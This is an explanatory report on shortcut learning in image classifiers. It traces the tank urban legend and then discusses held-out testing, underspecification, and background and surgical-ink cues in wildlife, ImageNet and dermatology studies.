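# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and whether testing or explanation can reveal it

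## The tank story and how image classifiers are tested

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "tank" or "no tank". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts these strengths until the labels come out right. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network applies, and it may differ from the rule its makers had in mind. Shortcut learning happens when a network comes to depend on an incidental feature of its training pictures, such as the background or the light, and fails when that feature changes.

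The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) gives the best-known version. The Army wanted a machine that would find camouflaged tanks. Its researchers collected 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a neural network on half of each kind until it classified them all correctly. The network then also classified the other 100 photographs correctly. The researchers handed the work to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny days.

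This story illustrates most of the basic terms used in testing. The photographs that the researchers used to adjust the network are the training set, and each has a label, the correct answer supplied by a person. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. Perfect accuracy on the training set proves little, because a network with enough adjustable connections can in effect store the answers one by one. This is why the researchers kept back some photographs, called the held-out set. A network that had only memorised its training pictures would have to guess on these, and the odds of guessing 100 yes-or-no answers correctly are 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. The held-out test therefore showed that the network had picked up some regularity shared by both halves of the collection, but it could not show which regularity, because both halves came from the same cloudy and sunny days.

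Simple arithmetic explains why the network failed on the Pentagon's photographs. Suppose its rule is "cloudy means tank" and half the pictures contain tanks. Its accuracy is then ½ × (the share of tank pictures that are cloudy) + ½ × (the share of empty pictures that are sunny). In the original collection both shares are 1, so the accuracy is also 1. In the Pentagon's photographs the weather presumably had nothing to do with the tanks. If the same fraction *c* of tank pictures and empty pictures is cloudy, the accuracy is ½*c* + ½(1 − *c*), which is ½ for any value of *c* and no better than chance. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use a distribution shift. Here the only shift is that the weather no longer correlates with the presence of tanks.

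### Versions of the story

Kaufman looked for the original event but could not find it. Gwern Branwen searched much further and, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions printed or posted between 1992 and 2017, along with two recollections of the 1960s.

The earliest full version in print that Branwen found is in Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two Berkeley critics of artificial intelligence, call the story a "legend" and place it in the early days of the perceptron, a kind of neural network from the late 1950s. In their telling, all the pictures show the same woods and the weather is reversed, with sun in the pictures with tanks and cloud in those without. They use the story in an argument about generalisation. Any set of examples fits more than one rule. A number sequence in an intelligence test, for instance,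 can be continued in more than one way, but people mostly agree on which continuation is sensible. The Dreyfuses hold that a network would need something like a human brain and upbringing to share that sense. Otherwise, one could equally say that the network had generalised correctly by a different standard, which the new pictures merely revealed.

In the same year, Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Kaufman noticed that this version omits the word "legend" and presents the story as fact.

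Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, told the story differently in a 2011 video, which Branwen transcribes. In his version, the perceptron separated the two sets of photographs perfectly, but a few hours later its embarrassed makers discovered that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One set of pictures was a little darker, and the machine was measuring the total light in the scene. His version doesn't mention the weather. Minsky had just told another story, about a friend in Italy whose perceptron could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky had looked through the scores and noticed that one set had whole notes in a bottom corner of the page where the other had quarter notes. He was vaguer about the source of the tank story, identifying it only as "one of our research institutions".

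Almost everything else in the story changes from teller to teller. It is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The network has to find hidden tanks, or tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. Instead it learns to detect brightness, clouds, the angle of the shadows (the tanks were photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch), or the difference between flattering pictures of friendly tanks and blurred spy photographs of enemy ones. People discover the mistake within hours, in a second round of testing, at a disastrous demonstration for the military, or when robot tanks start firing at everything on a hazy day.

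Some of these differences change the point of the story. In several versions the network fails as soon as it is shown pictures from outside the training set. That could be memorisation, which any held-out test would catch. The story illustrates a shortcut only in the versions of Kaufman and the Dreyfuses, where the network passes the held-out test and fails afterwards.

Branwen concludes that it is an urban legend. A widely repeated true story can usually be traced, through worse and worse citations, to an obscure document that resembles it, but this one can be traced only to Dreyfus. It also has other marks of an urban legend: a respected institution, a neat moral, oddly exact details that contradict one another, and tellers who suspect it is false but repeat it anyway. Kaufman adds that it lets the listener feel cleverer than the experts, which is a reason for suspicion. Branwen's conclusion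 seems right for the story as people tell it, though some smaller incident may have happened.

### A question at a talk

In a 2013 email that Branwen reproduces, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. He recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone gave a paper on training a random net to detect the tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up afterwards and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net might have learned only to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

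Fredkin claims only that he raised a possibility, and he does not report that anyone checked it. That modesty makes his account easier to believe, although he was recalling something from fifty years earlier and people like to be the source of famous stories. Branwen thinks that Fredkin's question was retold as fact, and that later tellers then had to invent how the researchers discovered the problem and why one set of pictures was brighter.

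Branwen's candidate for the talk is the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at the company Philco-Ford, published in a 1964 paper. Kanal described the project in a 1991 memoir. In 1962 and 1963 the group built a network of threshold units, which switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a set value. The first layer processed small overlapping patches of an aerial photograph, and further units combined the results. The group calculated the weights by statistical methods, not by the repeated correction used to train modern networks. The network worked well enough on tanks that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The funding then went to a rival optical technique. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's memoir mentions a failure, and the secrecy may explain why nobody published anything to contradict the rumour.

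A processing step described in a 1962 preparatory study also gives reason to doubt that this network relied on brightness. The step, called the Laplacian, replaces each point in the picture with a measure of how it differs from its surroundings. In its simplest form, it adds the brightness of the four neighbouring points and subtracts four times the brightness of the point itself. If the whole picture is brightened by an amount *b*, the neighbours add 4*b* and the subtraction removes 4*b*, so the result does not change. The 1962 study states that the operation eliminates the absolute brightness scale, and with it the gradual changes in brightness across a picture. If Fredkin was listening to a description of this system, the network could not have learned from overall brightness, at least once the group had adopted this step.

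This step does not rule out every version of the story, because sunshine also casts shadows with sharp edges, which a Laplacian preserves. The network in the Dreyfuses' version, which distinguished woods with shadows from woods without, could in principle still have worked. However, Branwen observes that the 1964 photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude and in similar, possibly controlled, lighting.

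A 1968 paper by Kanal, Randall and their colleague T. J. Harley, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, shows how carefully such a group would have tested. Their machine was to screen reconnaissance photographs and pass on to a human interpreter only those that seemed to contain a target. A typical photograph covered 1,000 by 1,000 feet at a resolution of one foot, or a million points. At each point the machine had to consider 60 orientations and 100 kinds of target, so every photograph offered six billion opportunities for a false alarm. They would accept one false alarm in a hundred photographs, which is fewer than two errors in a trillion decisions.

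They insisted on real imagery and on test samples independent of those used for the design, and they calculated how many samples were needed. A machine must find 59 targets in a row to support a claim that it detects 95 percent of them, because a machine with a detection rate just under 95 percent would do that with probability 0.95⁵⁹, a little under 5 percent. By the same reasoning, to support the claimed limit on false alarms, it must raise none in about 300 empty photographs. If the machine makes one mistake in a test, the required numbers rise to 93 targets and 475 empty photographs. They remarked at the end that published results of 90, 95 or even 99.9 percent correct more often than not show that a technique does not suit the problem.

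They were also not unusual in separating design from test. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), a paper in Bell's technical journal, already treated design and test as separate stages using different samples. A group of this kind is therefore unlikely to have mistaken memorisation for recognition. It could still have missed a reliance on the weather, because 59 correct answers in a row are good evidence of how the classifier will perform in service only if the test photographs vary as much as those it will see there. Fifty-nine photographs of tanks from one overcast afternoon would meet the count without showing whether the classifier works in sunshine.

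Kanal and Randall were also not the only people working in the field, so Branwen's identification is plausible but not certain. *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), an internal US government memo, summarises two briefings in March 1963 on learning machines for aerial photographs. One covered the perceptron and the other a "conditioned reflex" computer called CONFLEX I, whose prototype dated from the previous November. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes a contractor's experiments with a simulated CONFLEX on tanks against various backgrounds. The contractor's main complaint was a shortage of pictures. The Air Force and the Army had supplied some, mostly of civilian objects, but the contractor saw an urgent need for a standard collection with several hundred examples of each of several hundred kinds of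 target. When pictures are that scarce, it would be easy to make the mistake of photographing all the tanks on one day and all the empty fields on another, so Fredkin's question was a good one whether or not that mistake had been made.

### Who finds the fault

The story is often told as a warning, but many who tell it draw a lesson that its events do not support. In Fraser's (1998) version, on the web page *Neural Network Follies*, the scientists lock half of their photographs in a vault, and the network later classifies all of these correctly. The Pentagon is still suspicious and commissions a new set, on which the network's answers are random. For a long time nobody can explain this, until someone notices that the original photographs with tanks and those without were taken in different weather, one group on cloudy days and the other on sunny days. Fraser concedes that the story may be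 apocryphal but thinks this hardly matters, because it illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks: beyond a few dozen neurons they are "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". Null and Lobur, in a 2003 computing textbook that Branwen quotes, put the limit at 10 to 20 neurons and add that one cannot tell whether a network is basing its decisions on the right information or on something irrelevant.

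But the people in the story did find out what the network had learned, and they did it without examining the network's internals. New photographs exposed the failure, and a person who compared the old photographs found the cause. The same is true of the Dreyfuses' version, where the researchers return to the woods with a camera, and of Minsky's, where the cause is the film. Two of the versions Branwen collects describe rather good experiments. In Blay Whitby's, researchers show the network a scene in which a sand dune completely hides the tank, and it still answers "tank". In an anonymous account from 2015, a network in a missile seeker has learned to detect the trees of northern Germany, so it responds to other vehicles in the same forests but not to tanks in the desert. Fredkin became suspicious without an experiment, just by looking at the two pictures.

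Fraser's moral has some merit. The fault was discovered only after the network had gone to the customer, and the discovery depended on someone happening to notice. An engineer who could read the workings of the network might have caught the fault before delivery. Weather is also about the easiest thing to notice in a photograph. If the two sets had differed in some faint electronic trace of the camera, a fresh set of photographs from another camera would still have revealed a problem, but nobody could have identified the cause by looking at the prints.

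A real case from Branwen's page partly supports Fraser. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recalls a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the pattern of bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The trained classifier was surprisingly good. Then a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that weigh most in the answer, revealed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In Dietterich's brief account, the fault was found through this look at the network's behaviour, not through a failure on new photographs. But a map of where the evidence lies falls far short of explaining how the network computes its answer, and Dietterich's own lesson was about the photography. He concluded that one should always randomise, even without knowing what one is guarding against.

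Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger and would prefer that people use true examples. Those examples now include networks that classify real tanks in radar images. They raise a question that Fraser's moral leaves out, which is whether finding this kind of fault requires understanding how a network reaches its answers, or whether better testing is enough.

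## What a shortcut is and why held-out accuracy cannot show it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut. Every trained network carries out a decision rule, which is a way of assigning labels to images. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept to this arrangement. On pictures that broke it, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position and ignored their appearance.

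Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules are useless. For example, "answer 'star' if any pixel is white" fails even on the training pictures, since both shapes contain white pixels. Some rules fit the training pictures, including one that only stores each picture with its label. Fewer also pass a held-out test. In the toy problem, at least three do: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. When position and size vary freely, only judging by shape still works. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the held-out test but fail this last step.

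Nothing in the pictures makes shape the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", which is close to what the Dreyfuses argued with the tank story. Someone has to state the classifier's job and the conditions under which it must do it. A shortcut is then a decision rule that works on data collected like the training data but fails under conditions where the intended rule would still work. The last clause excludes pictures on which any rule would fail. If a photograph is too dark for anyone to find a tank in it, a wrong answer is not evidence of a shortcut.

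### Two rules with the same score

A cue is a property that a rule responds to, such as shape, position or weather. When a cue always agrees with the intended property, no held-out test can show which of the two a classifier uses. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if image *x* contains a tank and 0 if it does not, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the sky is cloudy and 0 if it is sunny. Suppose that *c*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every image that the collection process can produce, and that one classifier answers *g*(*x*) and another answers *c*(*x*). Any held-out sample *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ comes from the same process, so *c*(*xᵢ*) = *g*(*xᵢ*) for each image in it. The two classifiers therefore give the same answer on every image and get the same score.

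This argument doesn't depend on the sample size, *n*, so a million held-out photographs would separate the two classifiers no better than a hundred. Splitting the collection differently or reporting false alarms instead of accuracy doesn't help either, because every such figure depends only on the classifiers' answers. The same reasoning applies to the training images, on which both rules make equally few errors. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the 2020 paper by three of its authors, draws this conclusion about the stars and moons, arguing that position and shape both solve the problem as set, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape.

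The proof assumes that each classifier detects its own property perfectly. Real classifiers make mistakes, and a person who went through them one by one might guess the cue, although the score alone would not reveal it. For example, a network that detects the weather will make errors on hazy skies, while one that detects tanks will miss those behind a hedge. The two classifiers also differ internally and would treat other pictures differently, so the proof does not rule out finding the shortcut by testing new photographs or examining the network's internals.

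### When the cue is sometimes wrong

In real datasets, a shortcut cue usually fails to match the label occasionally. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, half of them with tanks, and the weather matches the label in 950. The other 50 are conflict images, in which the shortcut cue and the intended cue indicate different labels. One classifier uses only the weather. Another uses the tank and errs at random 5 percent of the time.

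| Images | Uses only the weather | Looks for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 950 on which weather and label agree | 950 right | about 903 right |
| 50 conflict images | 0 right | about 47 right |
| All 1,000 | 95% | about 95% |
| New images in which weather is uninformative | 50% | about 95% |

The totals agree because only 5 percent of the test images are conflict images. If *a* is a classifier's accuracy where cue and label agree and *b* is its accuracy on conflict images, its held-out accuracy is 0.95*a* + 0.05*b*. A fall in *b* from 95 percent to zero lowers this total by 4.75 points, and a rise in *a* from 95 to 100 percent raises it by the same amount. When the weather is unrelated to the tanks, half of all images are conflict images and the accuracy becomes 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*.

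In this case the test set did contain the evidence, and five conflict images would have been enough. A classifier that really recognizes 95 percent of tanks and empty scenes would get all five wrong with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But somebody would have to find those images by recording the weather in every photograph. People can do that once they think of it, but they are unlikely to record a faint trace of the camera, and scoring groups of images separately works only for cues that somebody has recorded. The test set must also be larger when conflicts are rarer. If the cue fails once in a thousand images, a test set of 1,000 will contain about one conflict image.

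When there are more than two possible answers, conflict images also show what kind of mistake the system makes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this to robots that follow instructions in words. During training, each task appears with an irrelevant visual cue, either an object or a pattern. The test pairs each instruction with the cue from another task and counts how often the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. This count distinguishes robots misled by the cue from robots that are merely clumsy, which a failure rate alone would not do.

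Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, base a formal definition on conflicts of this kind. They find three older ideas of a shortcut in the literature: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the image can disturb. In their view, all three describe a feature that is easy to learn and misleading. Their own definition uses pairs of images to compare two features. In the tank story, the images in each pair of the first set differ in weather but agree on whether there is a tank. In the second set, the paired images have the same weather, but only one shows a tank. A pair starts with a score of 1 if the classifier gives both images the same answer and 0 otherwise, and loses 1 if their true labels match. The average scores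 for the two sets are *S*₁ and *S*₂. Weather is a shortcut relative to the tank if *S*₁ is less than *S*₂, and the size of the bias is (*S*₂ − *S*₁)/2.

A classifier that follows the weather gives different answers to every pair in the first set, although the labels agree, so *S*₁ is −1. It gives the same answer to every pair in the second set, although the labels differ, so *S*₂ is 1 and the bias is 1. For a perfect tank detector, both averages and the bias are 0. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by whether they still work when conditions change, whereas this definition gives a number for a particular network, which can also be an intermediate value. Like held-out accuracy, however, the bias cannot reveal the shortcut in the original tank photographs, because every picture with a tank was taken in one kind of weather and every picture without a tank in the other. Both sets of pairs are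 therefore empty, and the averages are undefined until somebody takes more photographs.

Li and colleagues also prove that any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut, provided that some feature determines the label exactly. This is less alarming than it sounds because their definition counts almost any two-valued function of the image as a feature, including the classifier's own answers. Those answers have a bias of 1 relative to the true property if some of them are wrong. The definition is informative only once someone has named a cue worth testing, such as the weather.

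### Cues in the data and cues in use

If Fredkin was right that one tank picture was bright and the other dim, brightness was available, meaning that it carried enough information to predict the label. Availability is a property of the image collection, so it does not establish whether a particular trained network relied on brightness, meaning that its answers depended on it.

An auditor can easily mistake a cue that merely correlates with the label for one that the classifier uses. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined chest X-ray system that looks at the lungs and ignores the marker that a hospital puts in the corner of the film. An auditor tests the system on films from a hospital where the marker happens to correlate with pneumonia. The system's answers then correlate strongly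 with the marker, so the auditor reports a shortcut, although removing the marker would not change the answers. Janizek and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial images in which a cue was negatively correlated with the label during training but positively correlated with it in the auditor's images. A method that used only correlations between the cue and the classifier's answers got the direction of the cue's effect right in 18 percent of 60 trials.

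A network can represent a cue internally without using it to determine its answers. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses two separate tests. The first freezes the network's internal representation of the images and measures how easily a new classifier can detect the shortcut in it. The second trains whole networks and examines the rule each one uses.

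### Same training, different networks

When several rules fit the data equally well, training still produces one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. They introduce the idea with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and *D* separately. The values β = 0.5 and *D* = 4 give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so do β = 0.35 and *D* = 10. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 15 percent of the population will be infected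 at the peak and the second about 36 percent.

The same thing happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random parts of training, such as the initial strengths of the connections. On the ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. In a bigger network that had first learned from 300 million other pictures, the spread on pixelated images was smaller, but still several times larger than on the ordinary images.

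In another experiment, closer to practical use, they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values, this time in the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, the networks differed more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones than they did on the standard test set. The fifth type supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007).

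These networks failed in different ways despite identical training, so biased data cannot be the whole explanation. Finding that one network does not use a shortcut therefore does not rule out the shortcut in another network trained the same way on the same images. The experiments show that the networks had learned different rules and that held-out accuracy could not distinguish the better ones from the worse, but they do not identify the cue that each network used.

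### Why training favours easy cues

Luck only partly determines which rule a network learns. Training favors any change that reduces the error, and learning some cues reduces it quickly. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's "predictivity", or how well it predicts the label, from its "availability", or how easily a network can extract it. This report uses "availability" in a different sense.

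Researchers generated artificial data with two cues. The core cue indicated the right label 90 percent of the time and the shortcut cue less often, for instance 85 percent, but the shortcut cue was up to 64 times as strong in the input. To measure reliance, they compared how closely a network's answers followed each cue, then subtracted the reliance of a statistically ideal classifier, because the cues were correlated and even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Networks with at least one layer of nonlinear units between input and output could come to rely more on the strong cue than on the more accurate one, and this bias grew as the researchers added layers. Purely linear models showed little of it.

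The same happened with simple pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The square's colour predicted the label better, but when the circle took up four times as much of the picture, a ResNet-18 network relied more on the circle. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks often rely more on a photograph's background than on the object, since the background usually fills more of the frame.

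How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the positional shortcut in the stars and moons example. Reliance on a shortcut can also change during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the correct label. It learned to use colour almost at once, and digit shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards colour, and updating the network on smaller batches of images weakened it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut sooner the more closely it correlates with the true label.

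The digit experiment suggests why perfect agreement between cue and label is the worst case. Once a network has learned to use colour, its remaining errors come from images whose colour indicates the wrong digit, and correcting those errors moves it towards using shape. If there are only a few such images, a large network may be able to memorise them instead. If there are none, as in the tank photographs, no errors remain to make the network learn anything beyond the first cue that works.

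### Overfitting and adversarial examples

Overfitting is easy to tell apart from shortcut learning, because a network that has only memorised its training images does badly on an ordinary held-out test. Adversarial examples are harder to separate. They are images with tiny changes, often invisible to people, chosen to make a network answer wrongly. Geirhos and colleagues regard them as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, because the changes disturb faint patterns that really do predict the label in ordinary photographs. That seems right, but the two kinds of failure need different tests. Finding an adversarial example means searching for a change that makes the classifier fail, whereas a shortcut fails under ordinary changes, such as different weather or a hospital's new camera. A classifier could cope with those changes and still be open to deliberate attack.

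### Useful context

According to Geirhos and colleagues, people use context too, recognising objects faster in familiar surroundings, but their recognition worsens much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and networks have labelled empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep.

Whether a ship classifier should use the water around a ship depends partly on how clear the picture is. Suppose the water indicates the right label 95 percent of the time, and in poor light the classifier reads the shape of the hull correctly only 90 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the hull is right and the water wrong in 4.5 percent of pictures (0.90 × 0.05), while the water is right and the hull wrong in 9.5 percent (0.95 × 0.10). When they disagree, the water is right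 about two times in three, so the classifier makes fewer errors by following it. In good light, if the classifier reads the hull correctly 99 percent of the time, the hull is right about five times as often as the water when they disagree.

Relying on the water in fog is therefore sensible, and the definition allows it, since a rule that used only the hull would often fail there too. It becomes a shortcut when the classifier labels a plainly visible ship in dry dock as a building, or reports a ship in an empty sea. The conditions of use matter as much as the rule. Failing on ships in dry dock does no harm if the classifier will never be used there, but it becomes a fault if a port later uses the same program at a shipyard.

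### Rulers and surgical ink

Skin photographs are a harder case because doctors introduce the cue. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who helped train a skin-cancer classifier on 129,000 images, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to measure a lesion with a ruler only when it worries them. The classifier was therefore more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Novoa gave no figures, but *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. This shows only that the cue is available for a classifier to use, and even that depends on how the images are labelled. The annotations behind that figure mark 260 images as containing rulers, while an automatic method in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) found ruler marks in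 3,445 images of the same collection.

There is direct evidence that a classifier can rely on the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that European regulators had approved as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, before and after marking the surrounding skin. The network wrongly classified 17 of the moles as melanomas without ink and 58 with it. It recognised 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. Since the lesions were the same, the ink is by far the most likely cause of the extra false alarms. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures down to the lesion, only 3 false alarms remained. That is fewer than in the pictures taken before marking, so something else around the lesions was probably causing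 errors as well.

Ink can be good evidence that a lesion is dangerous, because the doctor who marked it may have felt it, watched it grow or heard the patient's history, none of which is in the photograph. Using the ink might be reasonable for a program that sorts old photographs of patients whom doctors have already examined. But this device is meant to help a doctor decide whether a lesion is dangerous. At that stage there may be no ink, and if there is, the program's output may only repeat what the doctor already suspects. Relying on ink is therefore a shortcut in this device, even if the doctor's suspicion was well founded.

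A single network's reliance on a shortcut can also vary with the image and the prompt. Janizek and colleagues added blue and purple dots to artificial pictures of skin and showed them to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a general model that answers questions about images. The dots made the model rate a lesion on darker skin as more likely to be malignant, with or without worked examples in the prompt, but had this effect on lighter skin only when there were no examples.

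D'Amour and colleagues use the ink example to show where their own explanation, underspecification, does not apply. Underspecification means that a good rule and a bad one score equally well, so a training run may happen to find the good one. But a rule that ignores the ink gives up real information about the label, so it must score lower on held-out images than the best rule that uses it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut as a spurious feature that, during training, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but carries none in use. Ink fits this definition, but the weather in the tank story does not, because the presence of a tank already determines the label. Held-out accuracy therefore gives an engineer no basis for choosing between a network that detects tanks and one that detects weather, but in the ink case, picking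 the network with the highest accuracy selects the shortcut.

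## Backgrounds, textures and sensor traces in photographs and medical scans

Researchers could test the effect of surgical ink by photographing each mole with and without the mark. A photographer cannot do the same with a wild coyote's surroundings or an elephant's skin texture. To test whether a classifier relies on backgrounds, textures or traces of the equipment, researchers have therefore had to collect new images or create altered ones. Both approaches have produced large drops in accuracy. But a drop can result from the alteration itself as well as from the missing cue, and much of the work since 2018 has tried to separate these two effects.

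### Animals at new locations

Biologists count wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A trap's background hardly changes between pictures, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background alone is a useful clue to the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten sites, then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same sites and on pictures from nine sites it had never seen.

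Excluding empty frames, the network misclassified 19 percent of pictures from familiar sites and 41 percent from new ones. A standard held-out test would have given only the first figure. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so species mix probably doesn't explain the difference. Training on more pictures from the same sites helped little. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, accuracy at new sites was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them.

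The results on cropped pictures also suggest a cause. The error on these was 8 percent at familiar sites and 20 percent at new ones, so cropping halved the gap from 22 points to about 11, as one would expect if the network had been using the scenery. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes the task easier everywhere, and the error at new sites was still more than double that at familiar ones. The crops also kept the lighting, the camera angle, some of the vegetation and any effects of the camera itself, since some traps used infrared and others a white flash. Scenery is a likely part of the explanation for the failure at new sites, but the experiment doesn't show how large a part.

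Detecting animals generalised to new sites much better than identifying them. Beery and colleagues trained a detector to draw boxes around animals and scored it using a measure that penalises both missed animals and false alarms. Its score fell only from 77 at familiar sites to 70 at new ones, and from 85 to 84 when it could use the most confident of several frames taken a second apart. Researchers still use these photographs as a test, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti to study how a change of region affects wildlife models.

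### Objects on other backgrounds

Images from a new site differ in many ways at once, whereas Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background, by cutting up ImageNet pictures and reassembling them. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

Researchers first covered each object with a repeated strip of its own background and trained networks on the resulting pictures. Although no objects were visible in the training pictures, the networks classified 40 to 50 percent of test pictures correctly, so the background was available as a cue.

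To measure reliance on backgrounds, the researchers took networks trained on whole pictures and tested them on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In one set, the background came from another picture of the same class, so a dog might appear on a different dog's lawn. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2 percent on the original pictures, 82.3 percent on the first set and 76.3 percent on the second. Comparing the two sets shows that only 6 points of the 20-point fall are due to the background being of the wrong class. The other 14 points were lost when the researchers cut out the object and pasted it onto a background from its own class.

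The wrong background lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in networks trained on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points in networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference by the number of labels and the amount of training data, but neither accounted for much of it. Networks with higher ImageNet scores were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they generally lost less accuracy when the background was wrong, so they apparently use both the object and the background more effectively.

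The paper's most quoted figure is 87.5 percent, the share of objects for which the researchers could find some background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case found by searching, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to an ordinary change of scene. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds removed most of the network's reliance on them. A network trained this way was 17 percentage points more accurate on the swapped pictures than a normally trained one, and it scored 15 percent on backgrounds alone, barely better than guessing. It did slightly worse on the original pictures, where the background helps predict the label.

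Newer networks still show the effect. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that combines information from different patches of a picture. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes using software under human supervision, and pasted in other objects that were related to the scene to varying degrees.

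The researchers measured relatedness with the networks' own final layers, where each label has a list of weights. The distance between two labels is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between their two lists, averaged over ten networks after putting them on a common scale. Accuracy fell in every network as the object became less related to the background, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The decline also appeared with distances based on networks trained without labels, which lessens the worry that a distance taken from classifiers must predict how classifiers behave. However, distances based on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, gave a different curve.

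The same networks still depended mostly on the object. Their accuracy was only 12 to 16 points lower on plain backgrounds than on the original pictures. With the object removed, six representative networks named it correctly in 13.3 percent of pictures on average, well below their usual accuracy but far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 labels closest to the right one.

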